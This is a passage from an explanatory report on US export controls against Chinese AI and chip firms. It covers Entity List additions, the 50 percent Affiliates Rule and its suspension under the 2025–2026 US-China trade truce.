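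"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cluster that trained GLM-130B in 2022 would be less than a third of the limit, but training a leading model in 2026 takes far more. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit simply by splitting a customer's work between sites.

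Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption helps large Chinese internet firms more than it helps a model developer like Zhipu.

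The new test is based on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of whether it is on the Entity List. An unlisted Chinese developer therefore faces the same limit as Zhipu, which can still rent computing power below that limit. Enforcement will also depend on what suppliers know about a data centre's customers, the same weakness that the Sophgo affair exposed in foundries.

### Inspur and the two-year gap

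BIS listed Inspur Group on March 2, 2023. The listing did not cover the group's separately incorporated subsidiaries, including its main server company, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, because BIS treated them as separate entities under its legally distinct standard. BIS added that company and five other subsidiaries, including Inspur Taiwan, on March 25, 2025.

BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (March 2025) says that the six subsidiaries contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, in particular by acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items for government or military projects. It does not say what they bought or when. All six received a footnote 4 designation and a policy of denial, which is stricter than the treatment of Sophgo and Zhipu.

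In 2023, American chip companies were trying to work out whether they had to stop supplying Inspur's subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. Executives from Nvidia and AMD faced questions that year about their dealings with Inspur Group. When BIS listed the subsidiaries, Reuters could not immediately establish whether sales to them had continued. Nvidia declined to comment and AMD did not immediately respond.

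The server company kept growing after its parent was listed, reporting revenue of about 115 billion yuan for 2024, up 74 percent on 2023. Inspur needs very large numbers of processors and had long built its servers around American ones. The revenue figures do not separate American parts from Chinese ones, but such growth would have been unlikely if the company had stopped buying from US suppliers entirely in 2023.

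Inspur's sales fell after March 2025 but did not collapse. The company took in about 47 billion yuan in the first quarter, which ended six days after the listing, then 33 billion in the second and 40 billion in the third. Third-quarter sales were roughly level with a year earlier, so the rapid growth had stopped. But in April 2025 the United States also began to require licences for Nvidia's H20, its main AI chip for China at the time. That would have hurt Inspur's server business even without the listing, so the listing's effect cannot be isolated from the sales figures.

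The March rule also left out some companies connected to Inspur. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aivres, a California company partly owned by Inspur, had sold an Indonesian telecoms company servers with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which a Shanghai AI firm was to use remotely. The Entity List includes only foreign parties, so it did not cover Aivres. A similar deal today would be several times the November 2026 limit.

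The ownership rule of September 2025 would have covered any foreign Inspur company at least half owned by Inspur Group, without a new listing. It might well not have covered the most important one, the main server company, because the group holds only about a third of its shares.

The delay was much longer for Sugon, the supercomputer maker that BIS listed in June 2019. Almost six years later, the March 2025 rule added Nettrix, Suma Technology and Suma-USI Electronics, which BIS said had given Sugon significant manufacturing capacity. The rule also added a fourth company, Henan Dingxin.

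### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The March rule also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute known for its openly released models, and a related company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. BIS said they had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes and had sought American items to support military modernisation. It applied footnote 4 to both, with a presumption of denial. The mention of chips may explain why the academy received footnote 4 and Zhipu did not. The academy said it was shocked, called the decision baseless and asked the US government to withdraw it.

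These 12 additions were among 80 that BIS announced that day in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), for reasons ranging from hypersonic weapons to Iranian drones. In September 2025 BIS added 23 more Chinese entities, including the chip designer Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and two firms it accused of acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC.

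## The 50 percent affiliates rule

BIS took two years to list Inspur's subsidiaries and almost six to list the companies that gave Sugon its manufacturing capacity. On September 29, 2025, it tried to end such delays with the Affiliates Rule, also called the 50 percent rule. The rule automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS doesn't have to name the company or find evidence against it.

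The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), counts direct and indirect ownership and adds up the stakes of all listed owners. It also covers a listed company's branches in other countries. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* cites BIS's example of a Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, which the company's listing had not previously covered.

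The restrictions extend from a listed owner to its subsidiaries but not to its parent company. They also don't apply to American companies, such as the Inspur-linked Aivres. An affiliate can ask the End-User Review Committee for an exemption, but granting one requires a unanimous vote to change the owner's entry on the list.

### Three examples

If one company on the Entity List owns 30 percent of a chip distributor and another owns 20 percent, the distributor is restricted because their combined stake is 50 percent. This applies even if the two owners are unrelated. BIS gives an example with stakes of 35 and 15 percent and the same result.

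The distributor is subject to the terms of its most restricted owner, however small that owner's stake. If the 20 percent owner faces a presumption of denial for all items and the 30 percent owner gets case-by-case review, the distributor faces the presumption of denial. The same rule applies to footnote 4 restrictions. If Cambricon owned 1 percent of a company and other listed parties owned 49 percent, a foreign foundry would need a licence to supply that company, even for less powerful chips.

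Exporters apply the 50 percent test at each link in an ownership chain and do not multiply the percentages. Suppose a listed company owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a server maker. The listed company's economic share of the server maker is only 25 percent, but the server maker is still restricted, because the holding company is restricted through its owner and owns 50 percent of the server maker. BIS's text gives a similar chain, in which a company is restricted because an unlisted but restricted company owns half of it.

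A single listed owner with 49 percent does not trigger the rule. BIS gives no example with that figure, but its guidelines treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign. The exporter should check that the goods are not meant for the listed owner, and can ship without a licence if nothing else requires one. If a second listed party owns 1 percent, the two stakes add up to 50 percent and the company is restricted.

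An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must determine the size of the stake, get a licence or qualify for one of the few exceptions before shipping. A stake known to be 49 percent calls for more checks but does not by itself block the sale.

Exporters are also strictly liable. An exporter that relies on a database showing 45 percent ownership by listed entities breaks the law if the true figure is 52 percent. BIS considers what the exporter knew only when it sets the penalty.

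The rule took effect the day BIS released it. Gibson Dunn's *Watershed moment for export controls* (2025) describes the two forms of relief, one for goods already in transit and a temporary licence for certain other transactions. The licence ran to December 1 and covered deliveries within a group of countries that includes most close US allies, as well as some joint ventures with companies from those countries or the United States.

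### How many companies it covers

WireScreen, a company that tracks Chinese corporate ownership, estimated that the rule would restrict more than 20,000 Chinese companies, compared with about 1,300 listed parties. Kharon, another data company, counted thousands of affected companies in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Both firms sell screening services to exporters, so they gain if the rule looks large and hard to follow. Still, the number of affected companies must be far larger than the number listed, because big Chinese state groups each own hundreds of companies.

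BIS expected only 245 more licence applications a year, including those from applying the rule to a list of military end users and some sanctioned parties as well. If WireScreen's estimate is roughly right, that is about one application for every 80 newly restricted Chinese companies. Many of those companies probably buy nothing from the United States, and many exporters would drop a customer rather than apply, so the number of applications is a poor measure of how much trade the rule would stop.

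### The arguments over the rule

BIS justifies the rule as a way to prevent evasion. A listed company can set up a new subsidiary in days, and under the legally distinct standard BIS had to identify and list each one. "For too long, loopholes have enabled exports that undermine American national security," Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). Supporters of tighter controls in Congress had complained about the same gap for years. The argument is strongest for a subsidiary that exists mainly to buy things for its parent, and weaker for an established foreign business that a listed company has bought.

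Others think 50 percent is too lenient. A shareholder with a third of the votes, like Inspur Group in its main server company, can often control a company if the other shareholders are small and scattered. Thompson Hine's *BIS expands entity list end user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that BIS tests ownership, not control, so control without a 50 percent stake is only a warning sign. An owner on the Entity List could also sell a few shares to a friendly investor and drop to 49 percent.

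BIS seems somewhat sympathetic to this view. It wrote in one heading of its rule that national security requires "the Affiliates Rule, or a Stricter Rule", and it asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. It chose 50 percent because the Treasury Department has long used that figure for sanctions and exporters know how to apply it. A control test would catch more evasion, but it would depend on board seats and private voting agreements that an exporter often cannot see. BIS can still list a company below the threshold by name.

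BIS received 29 public comments in docket BIS-2025-0017. Most of the business groups discussed here did not dispute that listed companies use affiliates to evade controls. The National Foreign Trade Council, a lobby group for exporters, told BIS that it understood the security concern but was worried about implementation (NFTC 2025). CTA, the consumer technology association, also filed comments. Start-ups and small and mid-sized firms, which can least afford to trace ownership through several countries, make up 80 percent of its members. Three university associations, COGR, AAU and APLU, commented too.

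The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, gave the fullest account of the practical problem in a later letter, *Request for Meeting Regarding the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026). Data companies must identify the affiliates, then screening companies must add them to their products, and exporters must test the results before relying on them. Ownership also changes, and reliable data on indirect stakes isn't always available. BSA asked for more time, clear guidance and an exception or delay for subsidiaries registered in countries that the United States treats as partners.

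BIS responds that companies already trace ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions. This is only partly convincing because, although the method is the same, tracing the holdings of sanctioned Russians does not tell a bank what a Chinese electronics group owns. BIS also conceded that the government's public screening list would no longer name every restricted company.

Two groups also objected to the rule on economic grounds. In SIA (2025), the chip industry's association urged BIS to postpone the rule and avoid "unilateral controls that disadvantage U.S. industry" against foreign competitors. USCBC (2025), the US-China Business Council's comment, predicted that Chinese customers would design American parts out of their products, causing "a rapid and durable erosion of market share" without a matching gain in security. In the council's member survey, 91 percent of respondents said China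 was important to their global competitiveness. Both groups represent companies with sales to lose, but Biren's and Moore Threads' experience suggests that customers are indeed trying to replace American suppliers.

Beijing rejects the Entity List regardless of the ownership threshold. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

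BIS and most exporters disagree less than the volume of complaints suggests. They mainly disagree about who should find affiliates and who should bear the consequences of mistakes. An affiliate that BIS had missed could keep buying under the old standard, whereas under the new one an exporter breaks the law if it sells to an affiliate it missed. They also disagree in principle about what evidence should be required. BIS needs "specific and articulable facts" to list a company by name, but the Affiliates Rule treats ownership alone as enough.

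### Rare earths and Nexperia

On October 9, 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value, compared with the usual US threshold of 25 percent for goods going to China.

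China's controls also had a 50 percent rule. Officials would in principle refuse exports to companies on China's control lists and to subsidiaries in which those companies held at least a half stake. This makes it hard to read Beijing's complaint as an objection to ownership rules in general.

China's commerce ministry listed the Affiliates Rule among the American actions that had damaged relations, and said it affected thousands of Chinese companies. But China had already restricted several rare earths in April 2025 in response to US tariffs, and officials could hardly have drafted such detailed new controls in ten days. The rule probably affected the timing of the controls more than their content. President Trump responded to them by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

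The dispute over Nexperia began at the same time. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips found in almost every car. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had listed in December 2024, so the new rule covered Nexperia from the first day.

On September 30 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the company's chips. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

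The American rule's role in this is disputed. Court records show that US officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to get an exemption. The Dutch economy minister denied acting under American pressure and cited the risk that Zhang would move technology and production out of Europe. These accounts could both be true. The temporary licence allowed deliveries to Nexperia in the Netherlands until December 1, so the rule had not yet cut off the company there. But the rule gave the Dutch a deadline and gave Nexperia's other managers a strong reason to separate the company from its owner.

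### The truce and the two suspensions

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, the day after the comment period on the Affiliates Rule closed. The United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year and to halve a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China agreed to suspend the October rare earth controls for a year and to let Nexperia's Chinese plant resume exports. China kept its April 2025 controls but promised to issue broader licences under them.

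The suspension began on November 10, 2025, six weeks after the rule took effect. The chip industry had asked for a postponement, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) states that BIS did not consider the public comments. The rule is set to return automatically on November 10, 2026, and BIS said it would keep studying the security risk from affiliates in the meantime.

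In August 2026 the software alliance was still asking whether the rule would return on schedule. The answer came when the US and China extended their truce by two months, after another round of talks and a Trump–Xi summit in September, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The two governments also agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, according to Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026).

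The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an extension of the rule's suspension on November 5, 2026, days before the rule was due to take effect again. The suspension now runs through January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension, reported no findings about affiliates and again did not consider the comments.

China made matching moves. It extended its suspension of extra tariffs and port fees, and of measures against 11 American companies on its "unreliable entity list", according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). It also kept export controls on 16 other American entities suspended for two months. China had banned sales of dual-use goods to those 16 in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control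 on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States will stay suspended until January 27, 2027. China kept its ban on dual-use exports to the US military in force.

### New listings since the truce

BIS appears not to have listed any AI or chip company based in China since the truce began. The evidence is good up to mid-June 2026 and more limited after that.

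In June, Reuters reported that the End-User Review Committee had approved more than 100 Chinese companies for listing in 2025, but the administration had held the listings back to avoid a fight with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) names the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT among them. Others made advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. In 2025, a senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

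*美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026) includes further details from the Reuters report. One source said Kessler had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. Philip Luck, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said BIS had made no additions to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. BIS did not address the claim directly and said it regularly uses many tools, including the list.

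The gap ended on November 23, 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say they had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). All seven face a presumption of denial for all items subject to the EAR. The listings took effect the same day, as 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) reports.

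The case is still partly about China. BIS gives "7Road International" as an alias for two of the companies, and Megaspeed was reportedly once part of 7Road, a Chinese games company. BIS could therefore act against a suspected route for chips into China without listing a company there.

### Was the rule a bargaining chip?

Critics of the truce say that Washington traded away a security rule, and that description is hard to dispute. BIS had called the old standard inadequate to protect national security, then restored it six weeks later without saying that the risk had changed. It later extended the new rule's suspension for the same two months as the truce.

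The trade can be defended as worthwhile because China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and no other country could have replaced that supply within a year. China's October controls threatened carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers far beyond the United States. Washington gave up a six-week-old rule in return for the suspension of those controls, and kept every existing listing.

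How good a deal this was for the United States depends partly on why China imposed the October controls. If the Affiliates Rule provoked them, the United States gave up the rule to undo damage that the rule had caused. If China was going to impose them anyway, giving up the rule was a small concession. The amount of preparation behind the controls suggests that China would have imposed them anyway, in which case the first suspension looks defensible.

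The defence is weaker for the unpublished listings. The White House did not include a pause in new listings in the terms it announced after Busan, and the unannounced pause has no end date. The committee had also already judged those companies individually to be security risks, which it had not done for the thousands of affiliates covered by the 50 percent rule.
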